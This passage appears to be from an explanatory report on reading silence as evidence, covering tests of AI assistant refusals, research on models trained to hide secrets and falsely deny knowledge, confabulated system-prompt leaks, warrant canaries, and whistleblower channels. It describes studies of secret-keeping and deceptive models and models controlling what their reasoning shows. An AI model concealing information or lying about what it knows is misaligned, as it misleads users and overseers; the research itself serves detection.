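The penalty made silence more common but did not improve conduct. Similarly, a manager who sacks everyone who reports an accident will see fewer reports. It is safer to penalise the shortcut when someone can detect it in the work, and to let the model admit it without penalty.

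Some models may also need less training than others to hide their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. An omission from such a model's reasoning is weaker evidence, because the model could more easily have made it on purpose.

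### Asking the same questions with and without the prompt

The customer, or more likely a researcher, can find out what caused the phone company's refusal by running a version of the comparison that economists used on Glassdoor reviews. She writes 50 questions about the rival's products and 50 on unrelated subjects, such as cooking and history. She asks the company's assistant all 100, then asks the same underlying model without the company's instructions. The table shows invented results.

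| Refusals out of 50 | Assistant: rival | Assistant: unrelated | Model alone: rival | Model alone: unrelated | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 45 | 44 | 2 | 2 | The company limits the assistant to its own business |
| Result B | 45 | 3 | 2 | 2 | The company restricts talk about the rival |
| Result C | 45 | 3 | 44 | 2 | The developer's training restricts it |

Result A looks damning if the researcher asks only about the rival, because the assistant refuses 90% of those questions and the model alone refuses 4%. But the assistant also refuses 88% of the questions about cooking and history. The company has evidently told it to stick to the company's own services, and the rival is just one of many subjects outside that limit. The gap of two percentage points between the groups has a margin of error of about 12, so it is no sign of special treatment. (Nor does it rule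 out a small amount.)

Result B shows the selective silence that the customer suspected. The assistant will talk about nearly anything except the rival, and the restriction disappears when the company's setup is removed. In Result C, the model avoids the rival even without that setup, so the phone company probably isn't responsible.

Even Result B doesn't prove that the company is hiding an unfavourable comparison. Its lawyers may have worried about false claims against a competitor and banned the whole subject, including comparisons the company would win. To test this, the researcher can divide the 50 questions about the rival by their true answers, which she has looked up. Suppose the rival does better on 25 and the phone company on the other 25. If the assistant refuses 23 of the questions where the rival does better and 22 of those where the phone company does, it is avoiding the subject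 whatever the answer. If it refuses 23 and only 4, it is avoiding unfavourable comparisons.

That last pattern would make individual refusals informative, because they would be 5.75 times as likely when the rival does better as when it doesn't (92% divided by 16%). A customer who initially saw a 50% chance that the rival's contract was cheaper should raise that estimate to about 85% after a refusal. Under a ban on the whole subject, the same refusal would leave the estimate at about 50%.

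The choice of unrelated questions also affects the result. An assistant that discusses history but not the rival might have a general rule against comparing products. A third group of questions, about companies that don't compete with the phone company, would show whether that is the reason.

The researcher should start a new conversation for each question, because a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing. She should ask each question in several wordings, since replies vary by chance, and have someone else classify the replies without knowing which system produced them. A pleasant reply about network coverage that omits the price should count as an evasion.

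Her hardest task is usually getting the same model without the instructions. The company may not say which model it uses, or may use a version that nobody else can buy. The usual substitute is the developer's API, a direct connection for programmers, but OpenAI can add its own messages there as well. Removing the company's setup may remove a filter along with the prompt, so she can't tell from Result B which of the two was responsible, though either would be the company's choice.

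### Models trained to keep a secret

The researcher in this example can never be sure what the phone company told its assistant. To test how well people can uncover a hidden restriction, other researchers have trained models to keep secrets the researchers already know.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training examples, so the model had to infer it from hints during training. Methods that used only the model's replies were effective at recovering the word, as were methods that searched its internal calculations for traces of it.

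This is encouraging, but the game makes the secret easy to find, because the model's job is to give clues to it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that one can sometimes guess the word from the hints alone. It adds two models with less obvious secrets. One follows a rule written in coded form in its prompt, and has learned never to decode or reveal it. The other behaves as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, and has learned to deny knowing.

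The third model is the most relevant to the phone company's customer. Suppose a user asks it what to wear to a wedding. It gives advice suited to a woman, but when asked directly, it falsely denies knowing the user's gender. Each reply looks harmless by itself. To detect what the model is concealing, an observer would have to compare many conversations and notice that the advice consistently fits women.

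These experiments start with a model known to have a secret, which makes success easier to recognise than it would be in real use. Someone examining an ordinary assistant doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so false alarms matter as much as successes. A method that always produces a candidate secret word, for example, would produce one even for a model that has no secret. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 assistants hide something important, and a method correctly flags 90% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 18 assistants that are hiding something and 98 that aren't, so the chance that a flagged assistant is hiding something would be only about 16%.

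Outside the laboratory, some politically censored Chinese models either refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or give the government's version of them. Many of these models are free to download, so a researcher can run one on her own computer with no system prompt or company filter. If it still avoids the subject, the cause is in its training.

A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen killings may not know about them, because the developer may have removed accounts of them from the training text. A model that repeats the official version may have read little else. Inconsistent answers are better evidence of suppressed knowledge, for example when a model sometimes gives accurate details of an event and at other times says it never happened. A single accurate reply might be a lucky guess, so the researcher should also ask about invented events. If the model gives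 details of a massacre that never took place, its details about Tiananmen are much weaker evidence of knowledge.

### When a model describes its own prompt

People often try to settle the matter by getting an assistant to recite its instructions. Sometimes they get a page of official-looking rules and post it online as a leak. The page may be accurate or invented. A model writes what is likely to come next, and a request for a system prompt is likely to be followed by something that looks like one. The model has probably seen many published examples, so it can produce a convincing prompt for a company that never wrote any of it.

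Asking a model for its instructions again in new conversations helps to tell copied rules from invented ones. If the rules change each time, the model is probably making them up. If long passages repeat word for word, it is probably copying them from somewhere, though not necessarily from the prompt.

In late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about Claude's core values. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), the model had absorbed the document in training rather than reading it in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used it in training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution, which was more than ten times as long as the model's published system prompt. Anyone who had taken Weiss's text for a secret instruction in the conversation would have been wrong about its source, even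 though the text was real, and might have expected the behaviour it described to disappear in a deployment with a different prompt.

Published prompts allow a more direct check of alleged leaks. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the text that the company sends to Claude at the start of every conversation on its website and mobile apps. If a user's alleged leak matches that text, the leak is probably accurate. If it contains an extra rule, such as one about a politician, the model may have invented the rule, the company may have changed the prompt since it last published it, or the rule may come from other text that the software adds.

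Most of what these prompts contain is mundane. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic tells Claude to send people to the company's support site for product questions Claude can't answer. The prompts also supply the current date, which gives users an easy way to catch one kind of false denial. A model can't have learned today's date in training, which ended earlier, so if an assistant states the date correctly but insists that it has received no information beyond the user's message, the denial is false.

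Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to businesses that use Claude through the API, so they can't show what the phone company wrote. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover the phone company either. Even an authentic copy of the phone company's prompt would show only what the company asked for. If the prompt never mentions the rival and the assistant still refuses to discuss it, the researcher needs the refusal counts to find out why.

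## Warrant canaries and statements of freedom to speak

An AI model that follows its developer's rules can tell a customer that it has instructions it won't share, but an internet company usually can't reveal that it has received a secret legal order. Some companies therefore publish a *warrant canary*, a statement that they have received no such order, for as long as that remains true. If the statement disappears, it warns customers that an order may have arrived. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it made people ill.

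### How a canary is supposed to work

Suppose a small email company states in each quarterly report, "We have never received a national security letter." The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records, but not the contents of messages, and it doesn't need a judge's approval. If a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure could cause harm, for example by interfering with an investigation, the law forbids the company to tell anyone it received the letter.

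The company receives a letter in May demanding records. It hands them over and tells nobody. Its reports usually state that it has received no such letters, but this is no longer true in July, so the company leaves the sentence out. A customer who compares the July report with the April one notices the omission and infers that a letter has probably arrived.

The customer can draw that inference because the company has a record of saying the sentence when it was true.

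Librarians put up the first canaries, according to Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*. Their signs told visitors that the FBI had not been there and asked them to watch closely for the signs' removal. The storage company rsync.net had a canary on its website by 2010 and didn't ask the government's permission. Some later canary publishers explained the signal to readers. The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015) said that its parent company planned not to renew the canary if the company received a secret order.

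### Can a government force a company to lie?

The legal theory is that an American government can order silence more easily than a false statement. *What is a warrant canary?*, a guide by the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), bases this theory on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things. For example, a court has held that New Hampshire couldn't require its citizens to display "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. If the FBI made the email company print its usual sentence in July, it would be forcing the company to deceive its customers. EFF knew of no case in which a court had upheld compelled false speech.

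Just Security's article quotes a federal judge, Robert Sack, who thought the distinction between forced silence and forced speech mattered. He doubted that Galileo's dispute with the Church would be as infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, rather than forcing him to say that the sun goes around it.

Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argues that a court should let the government force a company to publish a false canary only if the government can show that this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That would be difficult to show, because the government already has a less drastic way to hide the details, which is to let companies report secret orders in wide numerical ranges. She concedes that the government could reply that ranges don't hide the arrival of a first order, since everybody can see when a company changes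 its report from "none" to a range.

Others doubt that the theory would hold up in court. The security expert Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, called canaries a "high-school trick" that wouldn't fool a judge. According to *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*, Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, reported in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted thought a canary wouldn't work. The email company drops its sentence in July so that customers will understand why, and a judge could reasonably treat that as telling them.

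A warrant canary is most useful to customers if the company explains beforehand what its absence will mean, as First Look Media did. But that explanation also makes it harder to argue in court that the company has merely stopped talking.

The government also has a serious objection to canaries, which is that suspects read them too. In the *Twitter* case described below, Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues (2024) argued for the government in *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* that detailed figures would give adversaries "a roadmap" to where surveillance may be occurring. A spy can infer from a live canary that an email service is probably private, just as an innocent customer can.

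The theory doesn't hold in every country. Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns organisations to take legal advice before publishing a canary, because Australia doesn't allow companies to use canaries to get around gag orders for several types of warrant. If an Australian company has no canary, the law may be the only reason.

### What American courts have decided

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft report giving the exact number of secret orders it had received in the second half of 2013, including any zeros. The FBI objected to parts of it, and Twitter sued that October.

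Just Security's *US Government Makes Slight Concession in Twitter's Warrant-Canary Suit* describes a filing from early 2015 in which the government conceded that a company could say it had never received a secret order of any kind, as long as that was true and nothing else bound it to secrecy. But the government maintained that a company that had received one type of order could not say which other types it had never received. The government did not say whether it would try to keep a false canary in place.

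Later in 2015 Congress passed a law that lets companies under secrecy obligations report the number of orders they receive in bands starting at zero. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) gives the example of a company that has received four orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and no national security letters. If the company reports in bands of 500, it must report "0 to 499" national security letters and may not say that it has received none.

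The appeals court upheld the FBI's restrictions on Twitter's report in March 2023. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to claims of national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland* (Twitter had become X by then).

The case was about what a company may choose to publish, so it didn't settle whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a canary that has become false. No American court appears to have ruled on that question.

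The ruling does affect how to read a canary. Some companies publish separate lines for national security letters and FISA orders. If a company follows the government's rules, one letter requires it to remove both lines, so customers can't tell which kind of order arrived. A canary with the word "never" in it can also reveal only the first order, because the company then removes it and later orders change nothing that customers can see.

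Sometimes a company replaces its canary with a range. The image-sharing site Pinterest used to publish the line "National security: 0", but for 2015 it reported "0-249". EFF thought this strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, since it could otherwise have kept reporting zero. In 2014, officials were telling Twitter that it couldn't report zero even if that was true, so a cautious lawyer at another company might have switched to a range without having received a request. The government's concession made that explanation less likely, so Pinterest's change was stronger evidence of a request in 2015 than it would have been a year earlier.

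### Apple, Reddit and Silent Circle

On 18 September 2014 Apple stopped publishing its regular statement that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk. Some readers suspected that Apple had received an order. Wexler thought they were probably mistaken, because Apple had changed the format of its reports.

Reddit's case was harder to explain away. In a report dated January 2015, the discussion site said it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information, and that it would try to tell the public if it did. The next report, in spring 2016, omitted this statement. Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, who told users that "even with the canaries, we're treading a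 fine line". He then linked to a legal brief in which Reddit and other companies supported Twitter.

Huffman's answer fits a company under a gag order, but also one whose lawyers had become nervous about canaries, since the brief described their legal status as unclear. Schneier nevertheless stated as fact that Reddit had received a national security letter. Even if Reddit had received an order, it could have been a FISA order, because the missing statement covered both. More convincingly, Schneier added that he couldn't think of anything useful for the public to do about such a letter, because it can concern one user or millions and the missing statement didn't indicate which.

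Later in 2016 Silent Circle, which made encrypted messaging apps, removed its canary too. Its general counsel called this a business decision and said the company had received no warrant for user data. Sophos reported that people soon parsed his words and asked about warrants for other kinds of data. His statement could also have been true if the company had received a national security letter, which isn't a warrant. But he may have used "warrant" loosely to include such letters, as most people do and as the term "warrant canary" does.

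A founder of the encrypted email service ProtonMail told reporters that Silent Circle's claim "beggars belief", because his own company had received about 30 warrants. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Silent Circle had already closed its email service for fear that the government would seek the data, and so had less data for anyone to demand.

A company can also send a much stronger signal by shutting down. Ladar Levison ran Lavabit, an email service he had designed to resist secret monitoring. After he received secret orders for customer information, he closed the service and posted a message about the First Amendment, adding that "Congress has passed laws that say otherwise". Journalists guessed correctly that he was under a secret order. Routine reasons, which often explain a change in a report's format, very rarely lead a company to close a working business and complain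 about gag laws, so the guess was safe.

### What Canary Watch learned

EFF and several partners, including New York University's law school, set up a website called Canary Watch to track canaries, because inattentive customers may never notice that one has changed. The site started with 11 canaries and had almost 70 a year later. When it closed in 2016, EFF explained that the project had run its course and added that nobody had sent it a court order or a government request to shut down.

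The project's main lesson was that canaries give interesting but not definitive information. Companies often updated them days or weeks late, or not at all. Some canaries disappeared and came back later unchanged. Others moved to a new web address without warning, or vanished along with the whole site. Readers wondered whether small changes in grammar had legal meaning or were only proofreading corrections. These problems caused many false alarms.

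Nearly every canary was also different. Companies published them as plain text, PDFs and even pictures, and some renewed them daily, others once a year. This variety made it hard to check them automatically, and harder for a person to know what was normal for any one of them.

### What one missing canary shows

To work out how much a disappearance should worry a customer, suppose a company like the email provider receives a secret order in 2% of quarters. When an order arrives, the company removes its canary 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, its lawyers advise against removal or somebody forgets. The canary also disappears in 3% of quarters without an order, because of a website redesign, a late update or a change of staff. These figures are all invented.

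In 10,000 such quarters, orders arrive in 200 and lead to 140 removals. The other 9,800 quarters produce 294 removals. The canary therefore disappears 434 times, and about 32% of those disappearances (140) follow an order.

One missing canary has raised the chance of an order from 2% to 32%, but it is still about twice as likely that there was no order. If the same rates had applied to all 70 of Canary Watch's canaries, it would have seen about 12 disappearances in a year, and about 8 would have been false alarms.

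A canary that stays up is informative too. Of the 9,566 quarters in which it stays up, only 60 had an order, so the chance of an order falls from 2% to about 0.6%. Most customers, in most quarters, get only this modest reassurance from a canary.

The company can make a disappearance much more meaningful, mainly by preventing false alarms:

- It can publish the date of the next update and allow itself a few days' grace. Readers then know when a late canary has become a missing one.
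- It can use precise wording. If the statement covers every kind of legal request, an ordinary police subpoena that was never secret will kill it.
- It can explain changes. Apple could have written that it was changing its report's format and that the old statement was still true. A company under a secret order couldn't honestly write that.
- It can add a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the text. This makes it harder for somebody who has seized the website to keep a false canary alive, and a recent headline in the text shows that nobody signed it months ago. A signature can't show that the signer acted freely.

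The table adds these improvements one at a time, again with invented figures.

| Canary | Removed after an order | Removed without an order | Chance of an order after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 3% | 32% |
| With fixed dates | 70% | 2% | 42% |
| With precise wording too | 70% | 1% | 59% |
| With explained changes too | 70% | 0.5% | 74% |
| With signatures too | 80% | 0.5% | 77% |

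Preventing false alarms helps far more than ensuring that the canary is removed after every order. If the original company removed its canary after every order but still had a 3% false alarm rate, a removal would imply only a 40% chance that it had received an order.

Customers can improve on the 32% estimate by asking the company what happened, since a company with no order is free to say so. Suppose 95% of companies with an order and 20% of those without one would avoid a clear denial. An answer like Huffman's would then raise the estimate to about 69%. But if legal worries would lead half of the companies without an order to avoid a clear denial, the estimate would rise only to about 48%. The second figure seems fairer to Reddit, given the brief it had just signed, and both are far from Schneier's certainty.

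Silent Circle did issue a narrow denial. If 60% of companies without an order would answer that way, and 30% of companies with an order would, the denial should lower the estimated chance that Silent Circle had an order from 32% to about 19%. Customers could also have asked whether it had received any legal demand it wasn't allowed to discuss, and a "no" might have lowered the estimate further.

If several warrant canaries disappear in the same month, they may have one cause, such as a court ruling that frightens companies' lawyers, so the disappearances shouldn't count as separate warnings.

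### Canaries in 2026

Some companies still publish canaries. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, has had six on its site since 2019, according to *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. One states that the company has never turned over its encryption keys or its customers' keys to anyone. Cloudflare can receive many secret orders for ordinary customer records without making that statement false, so customers can't tell from it how often the government asks for records. But its removal would suggest something much more serious than an order for records.

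A small online service, artist.tools, published a more traditional canary on 13 July 2026. Its *Warrant canary* (2026) promises an update by 1 October and tells readers they may assume the worst if none appears. The fixed date is good practice, but the advice is too strong. A small service probably receives very few secret orders and has few people to remember the deadline. If an order arrives in only 0.2% of quarters and the other original figures stay the same, a missing canary implies about a 4% chance that an order arrived. The canary also covers all subpoenas and warrants, so a routine request in a fraud case could stop the updates.

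### Canaries for former OpenAI staff

In May 2024, after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a similar device for people. The post, on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, invited former employees who were not bound by a nondisparagement clause to say so publicly, and listed their answers. Such a statement is a *nondisparagement canary*.

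The proposal estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements. When it appeared, only 5 had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the agreements, and it counted 7 who had publicly said the terms didn't apply to them. Some on the list had gone on to senior jobs in government or at organisations that evaluate AI models. The proposal argued that the public could hardly trust them to judge OpenAI if a contract stopped them from criticising it.

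When the email company stops making its quarterly statement, customers compare its silence with its past statements. A former employee who signed the agreement in 2022 has usually never said anything about it, so readers have to compare that person with other people instead. In an example from the discussion below the proposal, Bob and Joe announce that they are free to speak and Alice doesn't, which makes Alice's silence more conspicuous.

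Silence about being free to speak is more conspicuous when more of the people who are free say so. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who had revealed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, said she was quite confident that the company had released most people from them. She had heard this from many former employees and knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not been released, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had left earlier didn't always get the release email, but the ones she knew of were released when they asked. She wasn't surprised that few had said publicly that they were free.

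Suppose Piper was right and OpenAI had released 450 of the 500. If only 5 of those 450 say publicly that they were released, readers learn that those 5 are free to speak, but 495 people remain silent, and 50 of them are bound. The chance that Alice is bound is then about 10%, the same as before anyone spoke. If 360 of the 450 say so, only 140 people remain silent, and the same 50 are bound, so the chance rises to about 36%.

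Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound until shortly before, suggested several reasons for the low response. Some people still feared retaliation, and some were still deciding what to say. Most didn't want to be associated with a controversy and had no wish to criticise their old employer anyway. A public list of names also puts pressure on people who can't safely answer.

One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing them from the nondisparagement clause. They wanted to announce it, but noticed that they were still bound not to mention that the agreement existed. Saying "OpenAI released me" would have revealed it, so they said nothing. Eventually they asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to talk about it, and got it. Other people received differently worded emails, so this problem may not have affected many of them. The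 case still shows that a person can be free to criticise a company but unable to tell anyone that they are.

A statement about the present avoids most of the problem. Somebody who never signed anything could truthfully write "I am free to criticise OpenAI", so the sentence doesn't reveal that there was ever an agreement.

### Could a contract require the lie?

One participant in the discussion, who stressed that they weren't a lawyer, pointed out that the legal theory behind warrant canaries doesn't cover private contracts. The First Amendment restrains the government, not companies, and company contracts often require people to say things. A future exit agreement might therefore require people to announce that they are free to criticise the company when they aren't.

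The participant thought that a court might refuse to enforce such a term because it was grossly unfair or contrary to public policy, and found it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to tell a lie. A company would also take a big risk by putting the demand in writing, because one leaked copy would be far more embarrassing than an ordinary nondisparagement clause. These are good reasons to think that the tactic would be rare, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI's exit agreements would also have sounded unlikely before Piper published them.

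If a company did this to everyone, a statement of freedom to speak would be as uninformative as praise that every departing employee has to give. The best protection is to make the statement specific, so that faking it takes several definite lies instead of one vague one. Someone applying for a job as a regulator could also give the statement to the hiring agency, since a private contract is no defence for lying to the government.

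Suppose the researcher with the farewell post later gets a full release from her contract, and the company confirms in writing that her shares are safe. She could publish this:

> 7 December 2026. I worked at [company] from March 2023 to April 2026. Today I am free to criticise [company], its leaders and its products in public. I would not lose money, shares or the chance to sell shares by doing so. I still have a duty to keep its confidential information secret. [Company] did not ask me to make this statement and did not see it before I published it. I plan to renew it by 7 June 2027. If I don't, please treat my position as unknown.

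The date matters because she might sign something new next year, for example to settle a dispute. The second and third sentences describe what she can do, rather than naming a clause, because people who signed the same contract may disagree about what it covers. Hilton's interpretation of one of OpenAI's terms, for instance, is very different from the proposal's. The sentence about shares also covers threats, like OpenAI's, to keep people out of share sales.

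Readers can tell from the sentence about confidential information that she still can't reveal a skipped safety test. But she is now free to criticise the company's published safety plan, so if she never does, they can give her silence about it as much weight as they would give the silence of anyone else who is free to speak.

Her last sentence is deliberately weaker than the one on artist.tools' canary. A person with a new job and a new baby can easily miss a date in June, so nobody should conclude from a missed date that a company has silenced her. A reader can write to ask whether she still stands by the statement.

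## Channels that make disclosure safer

A public statement that one person is free to criticise a company doesn't help a colleague who isn't. Suppose this colleague wants to tell a regulator that the company skipped a safety test. The law may protect her if she does, but only three people knew about the test, so her manager will have very few people to suspect when inspectors ask for that month's records.

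*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem as a game. If an authority acts whenever someone reports and never otherwise, its action shows the wrongdoer who spoke, so he can frighten the witness into silence beforehand by threatening to retaliate if the authority acts. Anonymity helps little when few people know of the wrongdoing. An earlier draft, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014), gives the example of two police officers on patrol, each the only witness to the other's conduct. It also cites experiments in which anonymous channels did not make people more willing to report.

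### Why an authority should sometimes act without a report

The game has three players: an authority, a possible wrongdoer and a witness. The authority first announces how often it will investigate after a report and how often without one. The wrongdoer decides whether to break the rules, and warns the witness what he will do to her if the authority investigates. She then chooses whether to report him. He never sees whether she reported, only whether an investigation follows.

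If an authority investigates only after a report, an investigation proves to the wrongdoer that the witness spoke. He can keep her quiet by threatening severe retaliation, and he never has to carry out the threat because she doesn't report him.

Suppose the authority also investigates a few people at random. A wrongdoer can still silence a witness by threatening her, but he has to punish her whenever investigators come, even if she said nothing. Otherwise, she could report him and claim the investigation was random. Keeping her silent therefore takes effort and may expose him.

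In an illustration from the 2014 draft, a wrongdoer gains 5 from wrongdoing, loses 10 if he is investigated, and loses 20 for each unit of punishment he inflicts on the witness. Under the economists' formulas, the authority should investigate half of all reports and about 5.2% of cases without a report. If the wrongdoer lets the witness report him, he loses 10 half the time, which cancels his gain of 5. To silence her, he must threaten about 4.3 units of punishment, and he would lose 87 by carrying out the threat. With the 10 from the investigation, he would lose 97 about 5.2% of the time, which also averages about 5. Either way, he does no better on average than if he had behaved.

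Ignoring half of the reports limits how many unaccused people the authority has to investigate. The witness's protection depends on the ratio between the investigation rates for accused and unaccused people, so an authority that investigated every report would have to investigate about 10% of unaccused people to protect her equally well.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe two ways that using random investigations to give witnesses deniability can go wrong. The investigations may hurt honest people so much that honesty stops being worthwhile. Deniability also makes it safer for malicious witnesses to make false reports.

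### What a low complaint rate can mean

Suppose staff complain about 2% of the companies that a regulator oversees. Perhaps only 2% of the companies have a problem, or perhaps nearly all do and most have frightened their staff into silence. In the general version of the game, a complaint rate under a single policy is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, from none of the companies to all of them.

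The regulator can learn more by raising both investigation rates in the same proportion, for example from 20% and 4% to 40% and 8%. An investigation then reveals no more about who spoke than it did before, so witnesses have no new reason to speak or stay quiet about the same conduct. Any change in complaints must come from changes in companies' conduct, and more frequent investigations push wrongdoers towards stopping. If the share of companies with complaints falls from 12% to 7%, at least 5% of companies must have been breaking the rules and stopped.

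That comparison needs many similar organisations, so it suits police stations or factories better than the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The economists' rule of thumb, which is to give witnesses enough deniability to complain before stepping up enforcement, is easier to use. A regulator who follows it should expect complaints to rise at first. An AI company that receives twenty reports after opening a safer channel may be behaving no worse than it was the month before.

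### Adding false complaints on purpose

An authority that doesn't want to investigate at random can *garble* the reports by deliberately adding random error, so that nobody can be certain who made a report. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 workers whether a manager has harassed them, and 200 answer "yes". The survey software keeps every "yes" but changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them.

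| Worker's answer | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (200 workers) | 200 | 0 |
| "No" (800 workers) | 160 | 640 |

The records show 360 complaints, or 36%. Anyone who knows the garbling rate can recover the true figure by subtracting 20% from 36% and dividing the result by 80%, which gives 20%. But a manager who steals the file and finds a particular worker recorded as "yes" can't be sure that she complained, because only 200 of the 360 recorded complaints, or about 56%, are genuine.

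Garbling answers protects complainants better when complaints are rarer. If only 2% of workers say "yes", a recorded complaint has about a 9% chance of being genuine. A recorded complaint is therefore also a poor reason to discipline anyone, so garbled answers are more useful for finding bad departments than for judging individual cases.

The random error makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 workers and a true rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for direct questions. With 40 former employees, it is about 19 points. That is poor, but a list experiment, which hides a sensitive item among harmless ones, would have a margin of 56 points.

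The statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomized response* in 1965. In a survey on harassment, each worker would privately use a spinner that picks one of two statements, "I have been harassed" or "I have not been harassed", and say only "yes" or "no" to whether it is true. Suppose the spinner picks the first statement 70% of the time and 20% of workers have been harassed. Then 14% of workers get the first statement and say "yes", and 24% get the second and say "yes", for a total of 38%. The interviewer knows the spinner's odds and can use them to calculate the 20% from the 38%, but a worker who says "yes" has only a 37% chance of having been harassed.

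The large advantage of Warner's method is that the worker controls the spinner, so she doesn't have to trust the interviewer's software. But automatic garbling only requires her to answer the question, while Warner's method requires her to understand and follow an odd procedure. A worker who has never been harassed must sometimes say "yes" aloud, and if she is nervous she may say "no" to be safe, which biases the estimate. Warner's method is also less precise, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points for 1,000 workers.

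### The garment-factory experiment

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling with a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* reports a sample of 2,245 workers in 2021. According to VoxDev, a website where economists summarise their research, the firm's senior managers wanted to improve their policies for workers and find out how much harassment there was.

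The economists surveyed workers by phone and randomly varied the method. Some workers answered sensitive questions directly. For others, the survey garbled the answers by automatically recording a random subset as complaints. The table shows how many workers reported each kind of harassment, with the garbled rates calculated from the published increases.

| Harassment | Direct questions | Increase with garbling | Resulting rate |
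|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | About 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | About 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | About 14.4% |

If the garbled rates are accurate, workers who answered directly reported physical and sexual harassment only about a quarter as often as it happened, and threats about 69% as often. The figure for threats is close to the 68% estimated earlier from Glassdoor reviews. Fear seems to have suppressed the most serious complaints most. If a safety researcher speaks at only a quarter of the free rate, her silence is almost no reassurance. By the earlier arithmetic, it would lower a 20% estimate of a hidden problem only to about 17.6%.

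Nobody could observe the true amount of harassment. Some of the extra complaints may have been false, since garbling protects liars as well as victims. But it would take many false complaints to produce threefold and fourfold increases. The results also come from one firm whose managers wanted to know the answer.

The experiment also tested two gentler approaches: having interviewers spend time building rapport with workers, and not recording which team a worker belonged to. Boudreau and colleagues' 2023 working paper reports that neither significantly increased reporting overall, though rapport may have affected men and women differently. Leaving out the team also made it impossible to see which teams had a problem. It is easier for a worker to see why a random "yes" gives her an excuse than to check that nobody will trace her answer.

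An outside body could run a similar survey of 50 safety staff at an AI company and ask whether the company had released a model before finishing a required test. If nobody said "yes", garbling at 20% would still produce about 10 recorded complaints. If 10 people said "yes", the survey would record about 18, a total that garbling alone would reach in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. But if only one person knew about the release and said so, the expected total would rise from 10 to 10.8, which is too small a change to notice.

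### Waiting for a second complaint

Many witnesses would speak if they knew they weren't alone. An *information escrow* holds a complaint in confidence and releases it only when a second person complains about the same thing. Callisto, an American nonprofit, built one for students who had been sexually assaulted, so that they could learn whether someone else had named the same attacker.

The weakness of the escrow is that a second complaint may never come. Suppose three people know about the skipped test and each has a 30% chance of using the escrow. At least one of them will do so in 66% of cases, but two or more will in only 22%, so most of the time when somebody complains, the regulator never sees the complaint. If each of the three instead had a 10% chance of using an ordinary hotline, the regulator would hear from at least one of them 27% of the time. In this example, the escrow would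 have to more than triple each person's chance of complaining to do better than the hotline.

In Bangladesh, Boudreau and colleagues found that victims were often isolated in their teams, which suggests that this problem is serious in practice. An escrow still works for these victims if one manager harasses people in several teams, but not if he harasses only one person.

A wrongdoer can attack an escrow by filing a complaint against himself under a false name. If the escrow reports a match, he learns that somebody else has complained. The operator can make this harder by checking identities and telling only an independent lawyer about matches. A court might also order the operator to hand over the secrets it holds.

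Even a good escrow makes public silence harder to interpret, because an outsider who hears nothing can't tell an empty escrow from one that holds a single complaint. The operator could help by publishing a deliberately imprecise count of unmatched complaints across many companies.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Six of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter were anonymous, so readers had to take the organisers' word that those six worked in the industry. A *ring signature* could have proved it. The cryptographers Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced the method in 2001 as a way to leak a secret.

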